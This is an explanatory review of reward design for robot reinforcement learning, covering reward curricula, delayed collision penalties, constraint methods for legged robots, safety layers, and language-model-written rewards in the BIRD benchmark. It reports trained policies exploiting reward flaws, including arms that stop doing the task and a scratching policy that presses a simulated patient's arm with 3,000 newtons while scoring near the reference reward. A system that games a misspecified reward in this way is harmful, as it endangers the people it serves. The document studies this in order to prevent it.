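Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, propose a *reward curriculum*, a schedule that changes the reward during training. The designer first sorts the reward terms into two groups. Task terms help the robot do the job, and behaviour terms describe how it should move. The reward at each step is

$$r=(1-w)\,r_{\text{task}}+w\,r_{\text{behaviour}},$$

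where $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Training then runs as follows.

1. The weight starts at 0, so the robot learns from the task terms alone.
2. The program tracks the average task reward and fits a line to its recent history, using a method that gives little weight to occasional spikes. When the line stays nearly flat for ten checks in a row, the program treats this as a plateau. The average must also be at least 1.5 times what a random policy earned, because the line is flat before learning starts too.
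3. The weight then rises steadily to its target over 200,000 steps.
4. The program keeps using the robot's earlier experience. It stores the two parts of the reward separately and recalculates the total with the current weight whenever it draws an old step.

Suppose a step earned 0.8 for the task and −0.4 for behaviour. It counts as 0.8 in the first phase, 0.65 halfway to a target weight of 0.25, and 0.5 at the target. Hindsight experience replay also recalculates the rewards of old steps, and both methods need an off-policy algorithm.

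Freitag and colleagues compared this with training on the full reward from the start, using two standard algorithms and three runs per setting. A simulated mobile robot had to reach a goal among fixed and moving obstacles. Its success rate, averaged over both algorithms and three target weights, rose from 52.4% to 65.8%. On four simulated arm tasks with a target weight of 0.25, the success rate rose from 62.1% to 97.6%.

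The exact schedule made little difference. In tests on a few of the tasks, switching after 500,000 or 1,000,000 steps worked about as well as detecting the plateau. Switching after 250,000 steps was worse but still better than no curriculum. Raising the weight all at once was nearly as good as raising it gradually.

### Where the curriculum did not help

The curriculum lowered the average total reward in several cases. The table compares some of these cases with the spinning task, where the curriculum helped most. TD3 and SAC (soft actor-critic) are the two learning algorithms.

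| Task | Algorithm | Full reward from the start | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger spinning an object | SAC | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Finger turning an object to an easy target | SAC | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Fish swimming to a target | TD3 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Arm pulling a cube | SAC | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Mobile robot | TD3 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

With three runs each, some of these drops may be due to chance. The curriculum results for the fish and the mobile robot varied especially widely between runs.

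A lower total reward also doesn't always mean a worse robot. With TD3, the mobile robot succeeded at least as often with the curriculum as without it. The robot gains 10 points for arriving, but at a weight of 0.75 it can also earn 0.75 points per step by holding the preferred speed without accelerating. Ignoring discounting and the other reward terms, 14 steps of cruising earn more than arriving. Freitag and colleagues found that the robot trained without the curriculum made smaller movements and took slightly longer. The turning task is a clearer failure because the curriculum also lowered the task reward.

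At a weight of 0.75, success on the arm tasks was near zero with or without the curriculum. The arms could do these tasks when trained on the task terms alone, so they probably learned the skill in the first phase and stopped using it as the weight rose. That would mean doing little scored higher under the final reward than doing the task. A curriculum can help a robot get past a local optimum, but it doesn't help when the best policy under the final reward neglects the task.

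A further test on the mobile robot supports this explanation. When the rising weight also shrank the 10-point goal reward, the robot trained with SAC did worse, because collecting only the behaviour terms became the better policy. The researchers therefore kept the goal reward at full size throughout.

A curriculum was also largely ineffective for self-driving trucks, according to a 2025 study by Pathare and colleagues that Freitag and colleagues cite. The curriculum added reward terms in three stages.

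### What the delayed terms protect

Few of the terms that Freitag and colleagues delayed are safety terms in the usual sense. For the arms, these terms penalise effort, abrupt commands and sudden changes in joint speed. Smoother movement can reduce wear on the hardware, but it doesn't stop an arm from hitting someone. For the mobile robot, the terms cover acceleration, speed and staying near a planned path. The speed term comes closest to a safety rule because it penalises driving too fast more heavily than driving too slowly.

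The mobile robot's reward has no collision penalty, and a collision ends the episode. The researchers report that penalising collisions in their tests "mainly hinders exploration" and did not lead to better final policies. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) makes the same remark about an earlier version of the method. Both versions scale the behaviour terms from −1 to 1, so that the robot can earn reward by continuing. If the terms were always negative, it could gain by crashing at once, much as Hao's arm did.

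The success rate also doesn't show whether the failed attempts ended in a crash or ran out of time. The results are good evidence for delaying smoothness and effort terms, but they don't show whether delaying a collision penalty works.

### An earlier schedule for a walking robot

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, had already used a penalty schedule to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs about 32 kg. A simulated robot moves unnaturally when the penalties on joint torque and speed are low, but it stands still when they are high, because standing is a good local optimum if motion is heavily penalized.

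Their solution was to multiply every cost except the main objective by a factor $k$ that starts at 0.3 and changes after each round of training:

$$k_{\text{next}}=k^{0.997}.$$

The factor reaches 0.41 after 100 rounds, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. The penalties therefore apply from the start, weakly at first, and increase regardless of how well the robot performs. Hwangbo and colleagues suggest choosing the starting value by watching the first hundred rounds to make sure that the robot doesn't settle into standing still.

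The researchers trained the policies only in simulation and then ran them on the physical robot, which beat its previous speed record by 25%. Even with a schedule, choosing the costs still took work. A policy for getting up after a fall took about a week to develop, largely because the researchers found it difficult to express hard impacts, fast-swinging legs and collisions with fragile parts as costs.

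### A collision penalty after a million episodes

In *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Lian and Zhang (2025) delayed the collision penalty. Their simulated robot has to find a named object, such as a book, using camera images of a room. For the first million episodes, the robot loses nothing for collisions, while a second network learns to predict from the images whether moving forward will cause one. For the next two million, the robot loses 0.5 points per collision and receives the network's prediction as an input.

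They measured how often the robot found the object in unfamiliar rooms without any collision, averaging over five runs.

| Training | Collision-free success |
|---|---|
| No collision penalty | 60.0% |
| Penalty of 0.1 from the start | 61.2% |
| Collision prediction only | 60.2% |
| Penalty of 0.5 in the second stage only | 63.3% |
| Second-stage penalty and collision prediction | 65.3% |

Adding the full method to other navigation systems also improved their results by 2 to 9 percentage points. It is hard to tell how much of this came from the delay. The early penalty was 0.1 and the late one was 0.5, so the comparison changed both size and timing. A run with a penalty of 0.5 from the start would have separated the two effects.

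The researchers then tested the methods on a TurtleBot4, a small wheeled robot, with 15 attempts per method in three cluttered indoor spaces. The robot reached its object without a collision 0 times with no penalty, once with a penalty from the start, 4 times with a delayed penalty and 12 times with the full method. On the real robot, a laser scanner replaced the camera-based collision prediction, so the increase from 4 to 12 reflects the reliable obstacle sensor at least as much as the training. The difference between penalizing from the start and delaying the penalty, 1 success against 4, could easily be due to chance with 15 attempts each (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.33).

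### Where the robot goes after a collision

Designers can also make training more forgiving without changing the penalty. In most navigation training, a collision ends the episode and the robot restarts somewhere else, so a robot that gets stuck in a narrow gap gets little practice at narrow gaps.

*Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets a simulated robot collide several times before resetting its position. Each collision carries a 10-point penalty, equal to the reward for reaching the goal. The learning algorithm still treats each collision as the end of an episode, so later rewards can't offset the penalty, but the robot stays where it is and tries again. The algorithm discards the first collision-free step after each collision so that it doesn't learn to treat the position after a crash as an ordinary place to continue from.

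Allowing two collisions per training episode raised the success rate from 93% to 96% on the training map and from 74% to 80% on an unfamiliar one, averaged over ten runs. In testing, any collision counted as a failure. The robot also reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% at least 36.7% sooner. Allowing 50 collisions gave worse results than allowing one, probably because a stuck robot fills its stored experience with near-identical crashes. Discarding collisions in which the robot's heading had barely changed made the results less sensitive to the number allowed.

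Wang and colleagues also ran the policies on two wheeled robots and one legged robot. Policies trained with two collisions per episode got through cluttered rooms where policies trained the usual way got stuck or hit something. These were demonstrations in four settings, with no success rates, so they show that the policies can run on hardware but not how reliable they are.

In *SEA-Nav* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a four-legged robot, collisions seldom end the episode at first but become more likely to as the robot learns to get closer to its goals. When a collision does end the episode, the robot receives a penalty and often restarts with the position and speed it had about two seconds before the crash, so it can practise the same decision again.

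A robot can learn a careless policy if it keeps earning reward after a crash. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) penalized collisions severely but let robots recover and keep exploring. When one of the resulting policies was tested with collisions that stopped a robot permanently, the average number of areas explored fell from 20.38 to 11.48. The average fell much less for a more cautious policy, which turned away from obstacles more often. Some drop is inevitable when robots stop early, but the difference suggests that the first policy relied on recovering from collisions. In the experiment that allowed two collisions, by contrast, the learning algorithm counted no reward after a crash.

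### Practising collisions before avoiding them

A robot that learns the task before the penalties practises unsafe behaviour first. In a simulator the only loss is computing time, and the collisions can be useful. Wang, Lian and Zhang trained a network to predict collisions, and it needed examples of them. When they kept training the network throughout, the robot collided less and less, and the predictions worked well in familiar rooms but poorly in new ones.

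On hardware, the same practice could damage the robot or its surroundings. In one version of the experiment, the robot trained by Wang, Zhang and colleagues hit something about 230 times even with two collisions allowed per episode, and about 5,600 times with 50 allowed. A small wheeled robot might survive a few hundred slow bumps, but they would be unacceptable for a 100 kg rover or a catheter.

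The simplest precaution is to finish the unsafe stage in simulation, as all of these studies did. The policy must then complete the later stage, with collision penalties, before it is deployed on a robot. The TurtleBot4 trained without a collision penalty never reached its object without a collision. Safety is harder to ensure when a robot keeps learning new tasks after deployment, because a curriculum that starts each task without penalties would repeat the unsafe stage.

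None of these experiments tested the schedule that Knox and colleagues proposed for cars, in which a small collision penalty grows to a realistic size as the driver improves. The closest was the visual navigation study, which raised the penalty once, from 0 to 0.5. Hao's distance penalty suggests a different approach for robots that must learn on hardware. It applied from the first step of training and made collisions disappear at least eight times sooner, and at its normal weight all 30 arms still learned the task. That reward also penalized standing still heavily, which probably kept the arms moving. With a sparse goal reward, which doesn't penalize standing still, the arms might have learned to avoid the target as well as the pillars.

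## Legged robots: constraints in place of penalties

A walking robot can fall, scrape its body along the ground, slip or overload its motors. A single collision penalty can't cover all of these, so designers usually give each its own penalty. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) counted between 6 and 14 reward terms in five earlier projects on four-legged robots. They write that tuning such rewards often takes several months. They replaced most of the penalties with constraints, so that the engineer specifies how much slipping is acceptable instead of how large the penalty for a slip should be.

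### Maximising reward within a limit

The standard way to write such a task is as a *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step the robot receives a reward and also incurs one or more costs, such as 1 for a hard landing and 0 otherwise. If $J(\pi)$ is the average return of a policy $\pi$, and $J_C(\pi)$ is its average total cost, the learner has to

$$\text{maximise } J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

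The designer chooses the limit $d$. Unlike a penalty weight, it has a plain meaning on its own, such as at most eight hard landings per run.

Many algorithms solve this problem by turning the constraint back into a penalty and adjusting its weight during training. In the *Lagrangian* method, the policy maximises

$$J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. After each round of training, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ if the cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below, but never lets it fall under zero.

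Suppose a robot can run at up to 3 metres per second and earns 10 points for each metre per second. At speed $v$ it lands hard $2v^2$ times per run, and the limit is 8. After each round, the multiplier $\lambda$ changes by a tenth of the excess over this limit. For simplicity, assume the robot always finds the best speed for the current multiplier, which is $2.5/\lambda$ or 3, whichever is lower.

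| Round | Multiplier | Speed (m/s) | Hard landings | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 18.0 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 12.5 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 1.45 | 1.72 | 5.9 | −0.21 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 2.01 | 8.1 | +0.01 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 8.0 | 0.00 |

A fixed penalty of 1.25 points per hard landing would have led to the same speed, so the constraint has only saved the designer from searching for that number. But if the designer later doubles the reward for speed, the right penalty becomes 2.5, and the algorithm will find it without any change to the limit of 8.

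In practice, the policy takes time to respond, so the multiplier can climb well past the right value before the cost comes down. Kim and colleagues avoided the method because it is sensitive to its settings and often unstable. It also works poorly when the robot must choose between two very different behaviours. In the earlier example of two routes past a drop, if the designer accepted one fall in 200 attempts, the multiplier would hover around 900 while the robot switched between the short route and the long one. The average fall rate over many rounds could meet the limit, but a policy saved at the wrong moment would always take the short route.

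*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) similarly describes constraints for walking robots as penalty terms whose weights change over time.

### What an average limit allows

A limit on an average does little to restrict the worst moment. A robot whose average contact force must stay below 20 newtons can press with 15 newtons on 99% of steps and 500 newtons on the rest, for an average of 19.85. Discounting loosens the limit further because later violations count less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a violation 300 steps into an episode counts 5% as much as one at the start.

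The designer can instead limit how often something happens. Kim and colleagues did this for six of their eleven constraints, including contact between the robot's body and the ground. Each step scores 1 if there is such contact and 0 otherwise, and the average score has to stay below 0.025. The robot could therefore drag its body for half a second in every 20 seconds. A limit of zero would rule this out, but the researchers consider that too hard to satisfy when the policy and the terrain are partly random.

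The joint limits are looser than they look. Each of the 12 joints adds a twelfth of a point to a step's cost when it leaves its permitted range, so one joint could be out of range on 30% of steps without pushing the average cost over the limit of 0.025. The trained robots stayed well below this limit. In about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, a real robot called Raibo had an average cost of 0.002 for excessive torque, equivalent to one overloaded joint on 2.4% of steps. This kind of constraint also counts all violations equally, whether the torque is slightly over the limit or twice the limit.

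### A barrier around the limit

Kim and colleagues enforced their constraints with a *logarithmic barrier*. For each constraint, they added a term to the objective:

$$J(\pi)+\frac{1}{t}\log\big(d-J_C(\pi)\big).$$

The logarithm hardly changes while the cost is far below the limit and drops steeply as the cost approaches it. Its effect is the same as a penalty with a weight of $1/(t\times\text{margin})$, where the margin is the distance left to the limit. With $t=100$, the value they used, the weight is 0.01 at a margin of 1, 0.1 at a margin of 0.1, and 1 at a margin of 0.01. (The algorithm also rescales rewards and costs, so these weights are only illustrative.)

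An untrained robot breaks most of its limits, and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. The algorithm therefore starts with a temporary limit just above the current cost. If the real limit is 2.5 and the robot's cost is 30, the temporary limit is 30.05. As the cost falls, the algorithm lowers the temporary limit until it reaches 2.5.

The barrier keeps pushing a constrained quantity down even after the robot has met the limit. Raibo's feet slipped at 0.15 metres per second on average, against a limit of 0.2. With P3O, which penalises only violations, they slipped at exactly 0.2. With $t=10$, the barrier sloped too gently, and the robot stayed far inside every limit but followed its speed commands less well. With $t=1{,}000$, the barrier acted so close to the limit that the robot's unwanted body movement ended up at 0.45, above the limit of 0.35.

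The reward had three terms. One rewarded the robot for following the commanded speed and direction, and the other two penalised torque and jerky commands. So the method still uses penalties, but only for things the designer always wants less of.

With this set-up, the researchers trained seven simulated robots, six with four legs and one with two, weighing between 11 and 135 kg. They changed only one of the three reward weights, the one for torque, from robot to robot. They also adjusted several limits to suit each robot's size, and for the two-legged Atlas they chose the range of the hip joints by watching videos of it walking. They then tested two of the four-legged robots outdoors. One of them, Raibo, ran across grass at 2 metres per second and climbed a slippery slope of about 32 degrees.

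The researchers also compared this method with a 12-term reward that they had carefully tuned for Raibo. They applied both, without retuning, to ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy as Raibo and has different legs. ANYmal C followed commands about as well as Raibo had when trained with constraints, but did much worse with the 12-term reward. The size of each penalty had changed with the robot's body, so the old weights no longer balanced the penalties.

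On Raibo, the constrained policy followed commands less accurately than the policy trained with the 12-term reward, with an average squared error of 0.498 compared with 0.359, but it also used less torque. Most of the gap in error came from the two methods using different formulas for the tracking reward. When the researchers used the same formula in both, the constrained policy's error fell to 0.367 and its torque rose to nearly the other policy's level. The constraints themselves therefore barely reduced tracking accuracy.

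### Fixing three gait faults twice

Kim and colleagues also describe, step by step, how an engineer corrects a simulated robot's gait, first with penalties and then with constraints. The robot starts with a reward for moving forward and a penalty for torque. It touches the ground with its body, slips, and does not trot. The engineer fixes these faults in that order, retraining after each change.

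| Change | Velocity reward | Body contact | Slip (m/s) | Gait mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Contact penalty, weight 1 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Raised to 100 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 2.10 | 0.50 |
| Raised to 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| Slip penalty, weight 1 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| Raised to 100 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Raised to 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
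| Lowered to 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Gait penalty, weight 100 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Raised to 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| **Constraints instead:** contact limit 0.025 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.44 | 0.51 |
| Slip limit 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Gait limit 0.025 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The engineer needed nine attempts with penalties and three with constraints. Most of the difference came from the last steps. Making the robot trot increased slipping in both cases. With fixed penalty weights, slipping rose from 0.09 to 0.12, which partly undid an earlier fix. With constraints, it rose from 0.05 to 0.09, which was still within the limit, and the barrier would have penalized a much larger increase.

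The comparison of nine attempts against three is probably too favourable to constraints. The engineer started each penalty at 1 or 100 and changed it by factors of 10 or 100. Someone who had tuned a similar robot before might have started near 10,000 and finished in four or five attempts. Choosing good limits also takes some experience, and for the main experiments the researchers chose two limits by looking at training logs. The account covers a single simple task and comes from the people who designed one of the two methods.

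### Losing a share of future reward

A simpler method builds on an old habit of ending an episode when the robot does something unacceptable. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT* (short for Constraints as Terminations), made the ending a matter of probability. Each violation gives the robot a chance of losing all its later reward, and a larger violation gives a larger chance:

$$\delta=p_{\max}\times\frac{\text{size of the violation}}{\text{largest recent violation}}.$$

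Suppose a motor's torque limit is 3 newton-metres, and the largest recent violation was 2 newton-metres above the limit. A torque of 3.5 exceeds the limit by a quarter as much. If $p_{\max}$ is 0.05, the chance of termination is therefore 1.25%. The algorithm reduces all later rewards by 1.25% when it calculates the return. It does not draw a random number or restart the robot, which carries on walking.

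For most constraints, which Chane-Sane and colleagues call soft constraints, $p_{\max}$ rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. With a discount factor of 0.99 and equal rewards at each step, a robot that always exceeded the limit by this much would keep about 44% of its return at the start of training and 13% at the end. Knee or body collisions and hard landings are hard constraints, with a $p_{\max}$ of 1 throughout.

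The researchers had to tighten the constraints gradually. When they made every constraint hard, the robot learned nothing and its average return was zero. The same happened when any violation ended the episode. A robot that has just started to learn breaks some limit at almost every step, so it never receives a reward that could teach it to walk.

The method works more like a self-scaling penalty than a constraint, despite its name. The designer never specifies an acceptable rate of violations, and the loss is always a share of the reward the robot could still earn, so a skilled robot loses much more than a clumsy one. When the robot breaks several limits at once, only the largest $\delta$ counts, so it has no immediate reason to correct the lesser violations. As with other terminations, the method deters violations only if the later rewards are positive.

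### What the real Solo robot did

The researchers tested the method on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot with weak motors. They trained it in simulation, then ran it over a real obstacle course. Cameras around the room tracked its position so that it could be given a map of the ground. Each version made 40 attempts at each obstacle, spread over four training runs. The last column gives the share of time that any joint exceeded its torque limit.

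| Version | Stairs, forwards | Stairs, sideways | Slope | 24 cm platform | Over torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for following commands | 100% | 42.5% | 97.5% | 77.5% | 0.5% |
| Following commands as a constraint | 97.5% | 85% | 95% | 85% | 1.7% |
| Style rules on all terrain | 50% | 40% | 30% | 17.5% | 3.7% |

The first version put the least strain on its motors but often would not climb the stairs sideways, where it had less information about the steps. In the second version, the robot could also lose future reward for straying from its commanded speed. It climbed more obstacles but overloaded its motors more than three times as often. The change traded safety for agility fairly directly, though the second version still stayed within its torque limits more than 98% of the time.

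The third version enforced some walking-style rules on all terrain, including one that kept the body level, while the other two enforced them only on flat ground. A robot has to tilt to climb a platform, so the level-body rule made climbing harder, and the robot also exceeded its torque limits more often. Adding constraints can therefore make a robot less safe if they rule out the easy way to do a task.

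In simulation on flat ground, the method also outperformed a version of P3O. It had an average return of 683, compared with 593 for P3O, and torque violations occurred 0.5% of the time, compared with 8%.

### Parkour from a depth camera

In *SoloParkour*, Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024) went on to train the same type of robot to climb, jump and crawl using its own depth camera. They first trained a policy in simulation with exact information about the terrain. They then trained a second policy that received only depth images and learned partly from the first policy's experience. The reward was the speed in the commanded direction, capped at the commanded speed, plus a small bonus that kept rewards positive.

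The real robot, which stands 26 cm tall, climbed a 40 cm step in 17 of 20 attempts and jumped a 35 cm gap in 14 of 20. It crawled under an obstacle 20 cm above the ground every time.

To find out how much the constraints limited performance, the researchers removed them from the second stage of training. In simulation, the unconstrained robot got further along the courses but broke its limits far more often. With the constraints, the robot exceeded the torque limit at the joints they examined less than 4% of the time on most courses. The researchers judged the unconstrained policy unsuitable for the real robot and did not test it there, so it is unknown whether the extra agility would have carried over. The unconstrained policy had also learned from a constrained one, which probably made it less aggressive than a policy trained without limits from the start.

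Constraints, like penalties, protect only against harms the designer thought to include. In the hardware tests, the robot respected its motor limits but probably drew more current than its batteries could supply, and this seems to have damaged them. The simulator did not model the batteries, and no constraint covered them.

### Humanoids with limits on energy and jerkiness

Two-legged robots are harder to constrain because fewer movements keep them upright. *ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limited the energy use of BRUCE, a child-sized humanoid, with a Lagrange multiplier. The real robot used about 2.3 times less energy to walk than one trained with an energy penalty and about 6 times less than one using a conventional planning controller. It also stepped more lightly and shook less.

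The researchers found the energy limit by adjusting it in steps, so they replaced a search over weights with a search over limits. They argue that limits are easier to search because an energy limit, unlike a weight, has a physical meaning. The comparison with the penalty depends on how well they tuned the penalty's weight. In simple cases like the running robot above, a fixed penalty weight equal to the final multiplier would give the same best policy as the energy limit. A gap of 2.3 times therefore suggests that the weight was too small or that training with the penalty got stuck.

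*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method of losing future reward to the Unitree G1, a larger humanoid. Its system, DeCap, sets separate limits for the arms and the rest of the body, because the legs need to react quickly to uneven ground while the arms may be carrying something. Joint acceleration, for example, is limited to 20 radians per second squared in the arms and 600 in the legs and waist.

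The robot starts to lose future reward at 70% of a limit. At 85% of an arm limit, the chance of losing it is 37.5% per step, so five such steps would take away more than 90% of the robot's later reward. In practice, the arms have to stay below or only slightly above 70% of the stated limit.

On the real robot, DeCap reduced abrupt changes in the arm commands by a factor of 2.5 and arm acceleration by a factor of 2.2, compared with penalties for jerky movement. The same limits worked on grass, gravel and slopes. The researchers chose these limits after measuring how an ordinary trained policy moved, so they needed a reasonable policy before the constraints could improve on it.

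### Where simple penalties did as well or better

The same study contains evidence against constraints. In simulation, Panchal and colleagues compared a reward with smoothness penalties against the original *CaT* method. The two were about equal for the arms, but the penalties did better on all four measures for the lower body. Average joint acceleration there, for example, was 16.8 with penalties and 25.8 with *CaT*.

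A likely reason is that a penalty always favours less acceleration, whereas this kind of constraint has no effect once the robot is within its limit. A penalty is the more natural choice if less acceleration is always better, but legs that move as little as possible may react too slowly on rough ground. These four measures cover only smoothness and energy, not how well the robot walked.

Better-known counter-evidence comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced these tasks. It compared CPO, the constrained method that learned to stand still under a very strict limit in an earlier example, with standard algorithms that added only a Lagrange multiplier. The simpler methods did better, contrary to an earlier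 finding. Achiam had led the development of CPO, so the result is unlikely to reflect a bias against it.

The winning methods still had a limit and adjusted the penalty to meet it, so this result does not show that penalties beat constraints, as is sometimes thought. It supports simple ways of enforcing a constraint over complicated ones, but it is not evidence for a fixed penalty chosen by hand.

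Later work on legged robots has not settled which method is best. Huang and colleagues tried four methods on their humanoid, which used the least energy with the Lagrangian method. Kim and colleagues had avoided that method as unstable. They also found that the computing time for CPO grows with the number of constraints, while their barrier method took barely longer with many constraints than with none. This difference matters little in a benchmark with one or two constraints, but a walking robot may have more than ten.

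### Correcting actions before the robot takes them

All of these methods influence the robot through training, and none blocks a dangerous action when the policy chooses it. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, point out that CPO keeps a policy within its limits only on average, which is not enough for equipment that must never exceed them. They added a *safety layer* that checks each action and, if necessary, replaces it with the nearest action that appears safe.

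The layer relies on a small neural network that predicts how an action will change a safety measurement $c$, such as the distance travelled towards a wall. The prediction is $c+g\cdot a$, where $a$ is the action and $g$ describes how strongly each part of the action affects the measurement. If the prediction exceeds the limit $C$, the layer changes the action to

$$a'=a-\frac{c+g\cdot a-C}{g\cdot g}\,g.$$

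Suppose a robot is at 0.85 metres and must not go past 0.9. It chooses a speed of 1 towards the wall and 0.6 along it, and each unit of speed towards the wall moves it 0.1 metres per step. Its predicted position is 0.95 metres, which is 0.05 too far, so the formula reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.5 and leaves the speed along the wall at 0.6.

Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. In ten training runs per task, the learner with the layer never broke a limit. They also tried penalising the learner for coming too close to a wall. At all six distances they tested, it still broke the limits in a large share of episodes. On the spaceship tasks, only the learner with the safety layer learned to reach the target. Touching a wall ended the episode, so the other learners rarely got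 far enough to find the reward.

The count of zero violations excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task that the researchers ran to train the predicting network. These episodes ended whenever the object crossed a boundary. The researchers suggest that a real system could use a cautious boundary where a backup controller takes over. They tested only one penalty size on each type of task, so the comparison with penalties is weaker than it looks.

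For a legged robot, a bigger difficulty is that the layer looks only one step ahead. This is enough to limit a motor's torque but often not enough to prevent a fall, so the recovery controller that Daneshmand and colleagues used took over earlier. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) also builds constraints into the controller, and engineers can set different limits for training and deployment.

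### How corrections interfere with learning

A robot whose actions are silently corrected may not learn which actions were wrong. In the example above, speeds of 0.6, 1 and 5 towards the wall all become 0.5 and earn the same reward. If the best speed is 0.3, a policy that currently chooses 1 earns no more reward for going slightly slower, even though that would bring it closer to 0.3. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*.

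They compared two ways of combining corrections with learning. In the first, the learner treats the correction as part of the environment and learns its effects from experience. In the second, the algorithm treats the correction as part of the policy and calculates how changing the chosen action would change the corrected one. The calculated effect is zero for any change straight towards or away from the limit, so the policy does not improve in that direction.

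Markgraf and colleagues proved that the two approaches are identical for one common family of algorithms, which choose actions at random from a learned distribution and estimate only the value of each state. For algorithms that always choose the same action in the same state, the second approach did worse, sometimes failing to learn on three of four simulated tasks (balancing a small drone, managing a building's energy use and steering around obstacles). The first approach had no such failures, probably because errors in the learner's value estimates kept them from being completely flat where they should have been.

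The usual remedy is to penalise the robot in proportion to the square of the correction's size. A speed of 5 then incurs a far larger penalty than a speed of 0.6, so the policy has a reason to move back towards safe actions. In the tests, the second approach learned reliably with these penalties, or with similar terms in the training objective, and matched or beat the first, but it needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

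This means the designer must again choose a penalty weight. On a pendulum task, large weights made one algorithm perform much worse. On the obstacle task, where the best route passes close to the obstacles, the penalty slightly lowered the performance of the algorithm that chose actions at random. But a badly chosen weight does less harm here than with an ordinary collision penalty, because it makes the robot slower to learn or worse at its task while the correction still keeps it within its limits.

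## Household and assistive arms: damage left out of the reward and put in

So many things can go wrong in a home that a designer can easily leave some of them out of the reward. A robot arm in a kitchen can chip plates, force cupboard doors or spill water on a laptop, and an arm that looks after a patient can injure the patient. Studies from 2026 include an example of an arm whose score hardly reflected such harm, and several tests of arms trained with a damage term in the reward.

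### Rewards written by a language model

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, uses a benchmark called BIRD to compare methods for writing reward functions with language models. Most of these methods follow the same loop.

1. Propose: a language model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions as short Python programs.
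2. Train: a learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each reward.
3. Evaluate: some methods score the policies with the benchmark's own measure, while others have a model that interprets images judge a video.
4. Revise: the language model receives the results and writes new versions of the most promising rewards.

Most of the searches ran this loop five times with eight rewards per round, so each trained 40 policies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards. In one round on a button-pressing task, the best of the eight rewards produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

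The loop automates the trial and error that Booth and colleagues observed in human designers. Most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. If the first rewards have no term for the force on a patient, later ones probably won't either, unless the feedback mentions force. The designer can also ask for safety at the start. The instructions that DrEureka, one of the methods in BIRD, gives the language model include a request for stable, smooth motion.

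### An itch scratched with 3,000 newtons

BIRD's care tasks come from a simulator for robots that help people with daily activities (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025, *Assistax*). In the scratching task, the robot has to find a spot on a simulated patient's arm, press with 3 newtons and move its tool at 0.1 metres per second. One policy trained on a language model's reward earned at least 75% of the reference reward, the hand-written reward that comes with the simulator. At one point it pressed the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain.

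The formula for the reference reward shows why this barely affected the score. At each step, the robot earns up to 1 point for having its tool at the target. Within 10 cm of the target, it also earns

$$4\left(\frac{v}{v^*}e^{-v/v^*}\right)\left(\frac{f}{f^*}e^{-f/f^*}\right),$$

where $v$ is the tool's speed, $f$ is the contact force, and $v^*$ and $f^*$ are their target values. Each bracket peaks at about 0.37 when the robot matches the target, so perfect scratching adds 0.54 points. At 3,000 newtons the force bracket is practically zero, so the robot loses the 0.54 points but keeps the point for being in the right place. One such step in a 1,000-step episode lowers a perfect score by less than 0.04%.

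The language model never received the reference reward, so this formula did not teach the robot to press hard. But several methods use the reference reward to choose the best policy on the care tasks. A dangerous press barely changes that reward, so these methods are unlikely to reject a policy for pressing dangerously.

The same policy scored poorly on Assistax's optional preference reward, which by default is at its maximum for forces between 1.5 and 3.5 newtons and falls quickly towards zero outside that range. Even this reward has no penalty for excess force, so presses of 10 and 3,000 newtons score almost the same. *Assistive Gym* (2019), an earlier simulator for care robots, included a weighted penalty for force applied away from the place where the person needed help.

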